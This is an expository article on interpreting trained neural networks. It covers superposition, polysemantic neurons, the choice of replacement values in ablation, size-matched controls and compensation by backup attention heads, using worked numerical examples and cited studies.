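# Inspecting trained neural networks whose parts cannot be cleanly separated: ablation, modularity measures and their limits

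## Why the parts of a trained network do not come apart

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by. The algorithm starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain the resulting network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to trying to turn a compiled binary back into readable source code.

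Someone inspecting a trained network can read every weight and, by running the network on an input, every activation (the number each unit produces on that input). They can also change any of these numbers, run the same input again and record what happens to the output. But the network does not come divided into parts with known jobs. A conventional program is divided into named functions, but a network's weights are stored in large unlabelled tables, and nothing guarantees that a good division of them exists. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as an open question when a network can be divided into semantically meaningful parts at all.

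### The parts that the architecture provides

The obvious candidates for a network's parts are the pieces designers build it from. The smallest is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, called its activation function, to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and in the simplest designs the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the input to the next.

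Most language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every later piece reads from this vector and adds its result to it. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP consists of layers of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. Attention layers and MLPs alternate. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and computes probabilities from them.

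Some of these pieces are easier to treat as separate parts than others. The heads in one attention layer run independently and add up their results. Each works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the stream without touching each other's information. The stream itself is harder to divide. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and an equal number of later neurons read from it, so the messages passing through it have to overlap. The stream also has no natural axes. Rotating it together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so a single number in the vector is not a meaningful part.

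### When one can study a part alone

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described a condition under which a complex system can be studied piece by piece. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, while large differences between rooms may remain. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon writes the process as a matrix with entries *r*ᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The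 entry is zero for cubicles without a common wall, large for neighbours in the same room and small for neighbours across a room wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal and leaves every entry outside the blocks below some small number ε.

In the short run, each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Someone inspecting a neural network would similarly like to study one block of units in detail and summarise the rest in a few numbers. Simon also wrote that systems that are complex without being hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would mean following the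 interactions of their elementary parts one by one.

Simon granted that nearly decomposable matrices are extremely rare among all possible ones. He still expected to find near-decomposability in nature, because he argued that complex systems evolve much faster when they pass through stable intermediate forms. In his parable, a watchmaker who builds from stable subassemblies finishes a watch about four thousand times as fast as a rival whose unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption. This argument may not carry over to neural networks, because ordinary training has no such interruptions. The algorithm adjusts the weights together, and a half-trained network stays intact between steps. Some trained networks may be nearly decomposable, but Simon's argument gives no particular reason to expect this.

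### The assumption behind lesion studies

Long before there were artificial neural networks to inspect, neurologists used the effects of damage to infer what unlabelled parts of the brain do. Concluding that an ability belonged to a region because a patient lost it after an injury there, called a lesion, rests on an assumption. Crusio (1997), in *Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption*, describes this assumption as more or less equating the function of a structure with the defects that appear after damage to it.

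In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, the psychologist Farah (1994) argued that inferring normal function from brain damage relies on a "locality" assumption, which is that undamaged components go on working as they did before the injury. She argued that this assumption is probably not correct in general. She still used damage to learn about the normal mind, examining selective impairments in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention and in overt face recognition. In each case, she found that the data led to a more plausible account of the normal mind if one dropped locality and assumed graded, distributed and interactive processing. Crusio supported her with an example from anatomy. The hippocampus is a very distinct structure and looks like a module, but it and the entorhinal cortex are connected in both directions, and each modulates the other's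 state. One therefore cannot assume that either would work unchanged after damage to the other.

Despite these objections, lesion research can still support a more modest inference, that a region is necessary for the expression of a behaviour (Fellows, 2012, *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*). But a region can be necessary for a behaviour without performing it. Cutting a car's fuel line, for example, stops the car, even though it is the engine that drives it.

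The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, in which the inspector replaces a unit's activation with an uninformative value and measures the change in the output. Ablation is much cleaner than a stroke because it disables exactly the chosen unit, and the inspector can undo and repeat it. But it also relies on the locality assumption, which can fail here too because other units sometimes make up for part of the loss. Even when no other unit compensates, inferring a unit's function from the effect of its loss assumes that the unit had a function of its own.

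### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and whose manipulation shifts the model's outputs towards or away from blue-related concepts. One could reasonably label such a neuron by its function. Some real neurons come close. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles, and supported the label with seven separate arguments. For one of these, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

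The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images that excite it as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more examples from earlier work on the image classifier ResNet50, including a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

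Polysemantic neurons make weights, as well as activations, hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the link amounts to 25 connections that one cannot consider individually. A single weight applies to all 25 pairs of meanings.

How common such neurons are depends on the model and the measure. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sorted the image patches that most excite the highly polysemantic neurons in one layer of a vision model, and the vast majority of these neurons split into two or three distinct clusters. For a small language model, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. The scoring method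 may account for some of the apparent polysemanticity. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to a dataset that included words with several senses. Among inputs with such words that activated the flagged neurons, about 57% of pairs shared a word form and did not represent different concepts. A neuron that responds to both river banks and banks that lend money may just be tracking the word. This is a good reason to distrust raw counts in language models, but shared word forms do not explain the example of lipstick and wild boars.

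### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a direction is a fixed pattern of activation across a layer's neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition occurs in networks small enough to understand completely. The model in the paper compresses a list *x* of *n* feature values into *m* < *n* numbers *h* = *Wx*, then reconstructs the original approximately as *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Column *i* of *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on the more important features.

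When most features were present most of the time, the model kept the *m* most important ones, stored them at right angles and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser (more often absent), the model began to store extra ones at angles other than 90 degrees. They explain this by two opposing effects. Each additional feature the model represents lowers the error, but features that are not at right angles interfere, so that the presence of one looks like a slight presence or absence of another. Sparse features seldom occur together, so this interference seldom adds much error.

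The smallest interesting case fits on a page. Let three equally important and equally sparse features share two neurons, with *b* = 0. The best arrangement that puts all three in superposition is an equilateral triangle, that is, three directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −0.87)

To read out a feature, the model multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the sums for the three features are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, so the readout is exactly right. The same holds when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present. The readout is wrong when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each is read out at half strength. If all three are present,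 their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

Now let the inspector zero one neuron at a time. The table gives the readouts for features 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Only feature 1 present | Only feature 2 present | Only feature 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Neuron 1 zeroed | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
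| Neuron 2 zeroed | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 erases feature 1 and leaves features 2 and 3 weaker but perfectly distinguishable. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact and makes features 2 and 3 identical. On the lesion assumption, one would conclude that neuron 1 represents feature 1 and that neuron 2 distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3. The first conclusion leaves out that neuron 1 also takes the value −1/2 for each of the other two features and supplies a quarter of their readout. The second assigns neuron 2 a distinction rather than a feature, which leaves features 2 and 3 without any neuron. No neuron here corresponds to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues define a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds, so the three features together fill the two dimensions exactly.

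The lesion map can also differ between two networks that behave identically on every input. Rotating the triangle by 30 degrees changes the directions to (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). The angles between them stay the same, so every readout of the intact network is unchanged. But zeroing neuron 2 now erases feature 3, and zeroing neuron 1 makes features 1 and 2 identical.

Knowing the right directions would help, but removing one feature would still alter any others whose directions overlap with its own. In the original triangle, the direction of feature 1 happens to coincide with neuron 1, yet removing that direction also reduces the strength of the other two features by a quarter. The same problem limits methods that look for better units than neurons, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary.

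The neurons in the example have no activation function of their own, so nothing makes the features align with the axes. The rotation argument therefore holds in full only for places like the residual stream. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear what generalises from the toy models to real networks.

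### Training does not reward separation

At least one real network, InceptionV1, seems to take a feature that has its own neuron and mix it with others. A neuron in one of its middle-to-late layers detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its input window and car windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads this car feature over a number of neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. They suggest that this frees neurons for other uses, and that a later layer can still recover the dogs so long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

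Training does nothing to discourage this sharing. The toy model's squared error measures the error in the readouts and has no term for how many neurons share a feature, and ordinary training objectives have no such term either. A network with cleanly separated parts therefore scores no better than a tangled one with the same error, and where neurons are scarce the tangled one may well have the lower error.

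Interpretability researchers need to divide a network into its natural parts, and the naive way is to follow the architecture. Sharkey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers. They cite polysemantic neurons in both artificial and biological networks, and theoretical work from 1981 that suggested representations need not align with single neurons. On this argument, networks may still have natural parts, but the architecture is a poor guide to where they are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also counts the choice of parts among the field's core open problems, and recommends that researchers let data about a network's behaviour guide their hypotheses about its mechanism.

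Average behaviour can also mislead, because a wrong division of a network can still pass an accuracy test. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* warns that a network cut into modules can keep its overall performance and still give inconsistent answers near its decision boundaries, where a small change in input changes the answer.

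## Ablation: removing a part and measuring the loss

To ablate a unit, an inspector makes four choices: the unit itself, a value to put in place of its activation, a set of inputs, and a measure of how bad the output is. The inspector then runs the network on every input twice, once intact and once with the unit held at the replacement value, and averages the difference:

Δ = average over all *x* in *D* of [ *L*(*M*ₐ(*x*)) − *L*(*M*(*x*)) ]

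Here *D* is the set of inputs, *M*(*x*) is the intact network's output on input *x*, and *M*ₐ(*x*) is its output when the unit is set to *a*. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The weights don't change, and later units respond to the new value as usual. A Δ near zero means the replacement made little difference on average over these inputs.

The loss can measure how far the ablated network's output is from the correct answer or from the intact network's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact network's output. This makes sense when the aim is to explain a network rather than to grade it, because a change to one of its wrong answers also counts.

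Papers that introduce a new AI system often contain a different kind of "ablation study". The designers leave out one element, such as a type of layer, usually retrain the system without it, and report how much worse it performs. This tests whether the element is worth having. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) thought that studies which alter a network's structure this way resemble a parameter search more than a biological ablation.

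A trained network can rely on parts that it would quickly learn to do without if training continued after their removal. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed a quarter of the filters (neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image) in each of the two most important layers of the image classifier VGG-19, one layer at a time, and then continued training the damaged network. After one pass through the training data, the share of images with the right label among the network's five best guesses was within one percentage point of its original value. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, the recovered figure was less than four points below the original.

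### What to put in place of the activation

A network has no setting for "absent", so some number has to stand in for the missing activation. The common replacements answer different questions.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Could one delete this unit from the network as it stands? |
| Mean | the unit's average activation over *D* | Does it matter that the unit varies from input to input? |
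| Resample | the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input | What happens if the unit responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest loss over *D* | How well can the rest of the network do without any information from this unit? |

Ideally, ablation would do damage only by removing what the unit conveyed about the input, an effect Li and Janson call deletion. But the replacement can also do damage by giving later units false information, which they call spoofing. In their example task, a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store, then stops just before naming the person Mary gave an apple to. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, correctly supplies "John". If resample ablation gives one attention head its output from a sentence about Anna and Paul, while the other heads still carry information about Mary and John, later layers receive a combination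 that no real sentence produces. Training did not prepare them for it, so their response may be incoherent, and the output may get worse for reasons that have little to do with the head's function.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes this extra damage. Li and Janson prove that its Δ is never larger than that of zero, mean or resample ablation. All of these methods choose the replacement without regard to the current input, so each uses either one constant or constants drawn at random. The damage from random constants is the average of what each would do alone, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

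Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task by ablating every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small in turn. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage under the older methods came from the replacement activation. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces the activation with one from the same sentence with different names, so that it stays consistent with most of the context. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907 (1 means the same order), against 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation needs a suitable partner for every input, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct one.

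A fitted constant depends on the inputs and the loss used to fit it, so one unit can have a different constant for each task. A low score does not mean that one could delete the unit.

The choice of replacement value sometimes matters less. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to a language model's individual predictions, substituting zero, mean or resampled values. The share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. Oskin's explanation is that a large contribution is lost whichever value replaces it.

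### A neuron that always outputs 5

The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see in a neuron whose output never varies. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input, and the next neuron computes ReLU(*s* + 5 − 5), where the 5 is the first neuron's output, the −5 is a bias learned in training, and *s* is a useful signal between 0 and 3 from elsewhere. In the intact network, the 5 and −5 cancel, so the next neuron outputs *s* unchanged.

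Under zero ablation, the next neuron computes ReLU(*s* − 5), which is 0 on every input because *s* is never more than 3. The signal disappears, so the ablated neuron looks indispensable. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's output with its average, 5, which changes nothing and makes the neuron look irrelevant. Resample and optimal ablation give the same result as mean ablation here.

Both results are correct. The network needs the 5, but only as a constant, and deleting the neuron while changing the next neuron's −5 to 0 would have the same effect. The neuron carries no information about the input, so it cannot be what detects *s*, although someone who used only zero ablation might well conclude that it was. Most real neurons have an average and also vary around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

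Zero ablation is the milder method in some networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to their mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that many ReLU neurons output 0 most of the time. If a neuron outputs 0 on nine inputs and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zero ablation changes the neuron's output only on the tenth input, whereas mean ablation changes it on all ten.

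### Early experiments

Lillian and colleagues ablated parts of a small network that steered a robot guiding a metal loop along a curved wire without touching the wire. They trained the network from scratch five times. Each time, they divided the neurons of its second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed one group at a time and recorded how the sideways and turning movements changed on 24 images. A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 ablated groups into six clusters by the changes they caused, and every cluster included groups from at least four of the five training runs. No single removal destroyed the network's ability to make a given movement. Lillian and colleagues concluded that the network, like the brain, had clear localisation of function.

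The evidence for this is weak. The groups came from a fully connected layer, where the order of neurons is arbitrary, so a group of neighbours is effectively a random selection. There were only two outputs, and each could shift only left or right, so groups from separate training runs would often resemble one another by chance. Removing a group also shifted the output in the same direction for every image, as would happen if its neurons simply added a constant amount to the output.

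Meyes and colleagues worked with a network that had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer, 10 in its second, and an accuracy of 94.6% on handwritten digits. They zeroed the neurons of the first layer one at a time, with very uneven results:

- Without neuron 12, accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points, and the network failed on most images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9.
- Without neuron 19, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, and the loss fell mainly on the digit 1.
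- Without neuron 6, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Three other neurons mattered about as little.
- Without neuron 3, accuracy fell by 25.4 points overall, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7.

Neuron 19 is the easiest of these to label, but the network depended on it much less than on neuron 12. Neuron 3 helped the network with most digits but hindered it on one, so the damage from removing a neuron is not a simple measure of its usefulness. Meyes and colleagues also found a sign of importance that requires no ablation. Across 20 further networks, the neurons whose incoming weights had changed most from their random starting values tended to be the ones whose removal did the most damage.

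### Class-selective neurons

Neurons that respond mainly to one class of input, such as cats, are attractive to an inspector because they come with an obvious label. Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely on them especially. For each neuron they computed a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, while one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

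They then zeroed each neuron and compared the damage with the neuron's selectivity score. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, removing highly selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

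The index measures only class selectivity. A curve detector, which helps to recognise many kinds of object, would probably score low, and Morcos and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to such features.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that when other researchers removed several units cumulatively, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial after all. If several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little damage, even when the information is essential. Ablation after training also cannot show whether the network had to develop selective neurons.

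In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training. They subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the loss, so a negative α discouraged selective neurons and a positive α encouraged them. When they trained ResNet18 on a reduced version of ImageNet with α = −1, its average selectivity was 0.22 and its accuracy 53.6%, compared with 0.35 and 51.6% without the added term. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Reducing selectivity roughly twentyfold in ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at α = 5.

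The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of many neurons, which the index would miss. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. Their experiments, which covered only image classifiers, show that these networks can work well with few class-selective neurons. Ablating a finished network could not have shown this. Timing also seems to matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs, or passes through the data.

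### Random units and perturbations of equal size

A drop in accuracy means little without a control, and the simplest control is to remove the same number of units at random. Oskin did this with a 12-layer language model that has the architecture of GPT-2 small. The model has 46,080 components, each either an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head (one of the 64 numbers the head produces). For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by how much they added to the logit of the predicted token and removed them from the top. Removing 13 components was enough to change half of the predictions that could be changed this way, and removing 128 was enough to change nearly all of them. Removing the same number of random components changed at most 5% of predictions.

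This rules out the possibility that removing any 13 components would have had the same effect. But a random component probably writes much less to the residual stream than a top-ranked one, so the control matches the number of components removed but not the size of the disturbance. Networks may also be more sensitive to damage in some places than in others, regardless of what the removed unit was computing.

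Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for the size and location of the change that ablation makes. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Mean ablation replaces a block's output *x* with the average *x̄*. This is equivalent to adding the vector *x̄* − *x* to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. If the real change is (3, −1, 0), the shuffled one might be (0, 3, −1). The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed. If both changes do equal damage, the damage from ablation is not evidence of what the block does.

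This comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles per block. In the smallest of three MambaVision models, removing a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes closely reproduced this pattern. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the real ablations did 0.016 points less damage than the shuffled ones, with a 90% interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more. Removing a block did significantly more damage than its control in only one case, by 0.19 points. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy the most, by 1.13 points, so a standard analysis would count it as the most important. The shuffled changes at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average.

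This agreement is informative because the test can detect when a block's content matters. Kousar and Zia showed this by running it on two classifiers without Mamba blocks. In DeiT-Small, the real and shuffled ablations caused significantly different damage in seven of 12 layers, with the real ablation worse by up to 4.2 points. In Swin-T, the damage differed in eight of 12 blocks, with the real ablation worse by up to 1.0 point.

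MambaVision's result partly reflects how little each of its blocks matters. If ablating a block does only 0.1 points of damage, that damage can hardly differ from the control's by a whole point. Kousar and Zia therefore also scaled the differences by the damage. On this scale, 0 means that shuffled changes account for all the damage, and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage. The smallest MambaVision model scored 0.20, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. MambaVision's blocks also matter more together than their separate ablations suggest.

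The control can also mislead. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled changes caused a loss of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling puts large numbers where the network normally receives small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore added a version that keeps every number in place and randomly flips the signs of about half of them, which gave nearly the same average result for MambaVision. A single shuffle is also unreliable. For one Swin-T block, the real ablation appeared 1.65 points worse than the control with one shuffle, but only 0.32 points worse with ten.

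Their study also shows that the result of a mean ablation can depend on which inputs are used to compute the mean. When they enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels and recomputed the average activations, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than their shuffled controls. When they used the old averages from the smaller images, the difference disappeared, because the mismatched averages added an error to both the real ablations and the controls that hid the effect.

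### Damage to other outputs

An ablation can lower the score of the right answer by disrupting the model's output in general. To check for this, Oskin divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all other tokens' logits. A high ratio means the damage is specific to the prediction. The table gives the ratio for three ways of choosing which components to remove.

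| Components chosen by | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Largest contribution, ignoring sign | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Largest activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Removing the components with the largest activations disturbs the whole vocabulary, so activation size alone does not explain the effect of removing the components with the largest signed contributions. This partly addresses the concern about size that the random control left open.

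### Choosing the output measure

The raw logit of the predicted token is an unreliable measure of damage. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing components shrinks the stream, the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains, and all the logits can rise together. Suppose a removal raises the predicted token's logit from 12 to 13 and its closest rival's from 10 to 12.5. The increase in the predicted token's logit suggests that the removed component had been lowering it, but the token's lead has shrunk from 2 to 0.5. Oskin recommends measuring this lead, called the margin, because a shift common to all logits cancels out of it. In Oskin's own model, the two measures disagreed about the direction of the effect in only 3% of cases at the median number of components removed, but in some models trained by others they disagreed in up to 45%.

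Removing a part can also lower accuracy while raising the average log-probability of the correct class, as happened with the last attention block in the smallest MambaVision model. Kousar and Zia attribute the differences in log-probability to changes in the model's confidence rather than in how it orders the classes, because real and shuffled ablations had almost equal effects on the correct class's rank among all 1,000.

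The number of components that count as important also depends on whether contributions that lower a logit are subtracted from those that raise it or added to them. If the supporting contributions add up to 60 and the opposing ones to 50, the net is 10 and the absolute total, which ignores signs, is 110. Ninety percent of the prediction could then mean 9 or 99. For the median prediction in Oskin's model, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net and 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total. Oskin argues for the smaller number, saying that the opposing contributions mostly reflect general upkeep of the residual stream. But the smaller number relies on the remaining contributions cancelling one another, which they do only while they all stay in place.

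These sums also don't predict how much a removal will lower the logit. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of what those components had contributed, because the remaining components made up for the rest.

A clean ablation result can even be a sign of a bad network. Oskin trained the same model eight times with different random starting points, and three runs turned out poorly. In the run that was worst at predicting text, a single component accounted for 90% of a typical prediction, and removing it changed the answer. By Oskin's measures, this network was the easiest of the eight to explain.

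## When other parts compensate for the one removed

In Oskin's removal experiments, the remaining components made up for about half of the lost contribution. A unit can therefore be important and still look dispensable when an inspector ablates it alone. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair, although nothing in the network detects the damage. Later units apply their usual functions to changed inputs, and some then contribute more to the behaviour or oppose it less.

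### Interaction effects

Suppose a network's output is max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two activations, and *a* = *b* = 1. Zeroing either unit leaves the output at 1, and zeroing both lowers it to 0. If the output is *a* × *b* instead, zeroing either unit lowers it to 0, and zeroing the other as well has no further effect. The interaction effect is the drop in output from ablating both units minus the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone.

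| Output | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Loss without both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| *a* × *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| *a* + *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the effect is positive, each unit compensates for the loss of the other, so single ablations understate the pair's contribution. When it is negative, the output needs both units, and adding the losses from the single ablations counts the same damage twice.

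For a larger group *T*, the interaction effect is what remains of the joint loss after accounting for all the smaller groups within it:

*I*(*T*) = sum over all subsets *A* of *T* of (−1)^(|*T*| − |*A*|) × *D*(*A*)

The three-way effect of ablating three units is the loss from ablating all three together, minus the losses from ablating each pair, plus the losses from ablating each unit alone. Its sign is harder to interpret than the sign of a two-way effect, because the effect is +1 for both the maximum and the product of three activations equal to 1. The number of subsets also doubles with every added unit, so a full account of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10⁴³ ablations.

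A small loss from a single ablation does not prove that anything compensated. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares ablation with activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another chosen input. In a network that adds up its units' contributions, patching measures how much a unit's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one of them. Suppose two units each output 3 on one input and −1 on another, and the network answers "yes" when their sum is positive. On the second input the sum is −2. Patching either unit raises it to 3 − 1 = 2 and flips the answer, but zeroing either unit raises it only to −1. Each unit therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though neither responds to the other and their interaction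 effect is zero.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of compensation comes from the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person Mary gave an apple to. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. A circuit is a subset of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Several groups of heads in the earlier layers detect that the name Mary occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here Mary) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where name movers attend to John and raise John's logit. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

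Three name-mover heads supply most of the direct support for the right answer, yet the model still does well without them. Wang and colleagues therefore removed all three and looked for other heads that now supported the answer. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), Wang's team chose eight backup name movers whose direct effect after the removal exceeded a 2% threshold, but only four behaved much like name movers.

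Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation by zeroing the three name movers. They scored performance by the margin, here the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
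| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups.

Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the losses from removing each head separately (0.67). Removing only the three name movers lowered it by 0.28, and removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Treating each group as one unit therefore gives an interaction effect of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, the same sign as in the max(*a*, *b*) example. For eleven random heads, the joint loss was about equal to the sum of the separate losses. The model kept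 about half of its original margin without all eleven name movers and backups.

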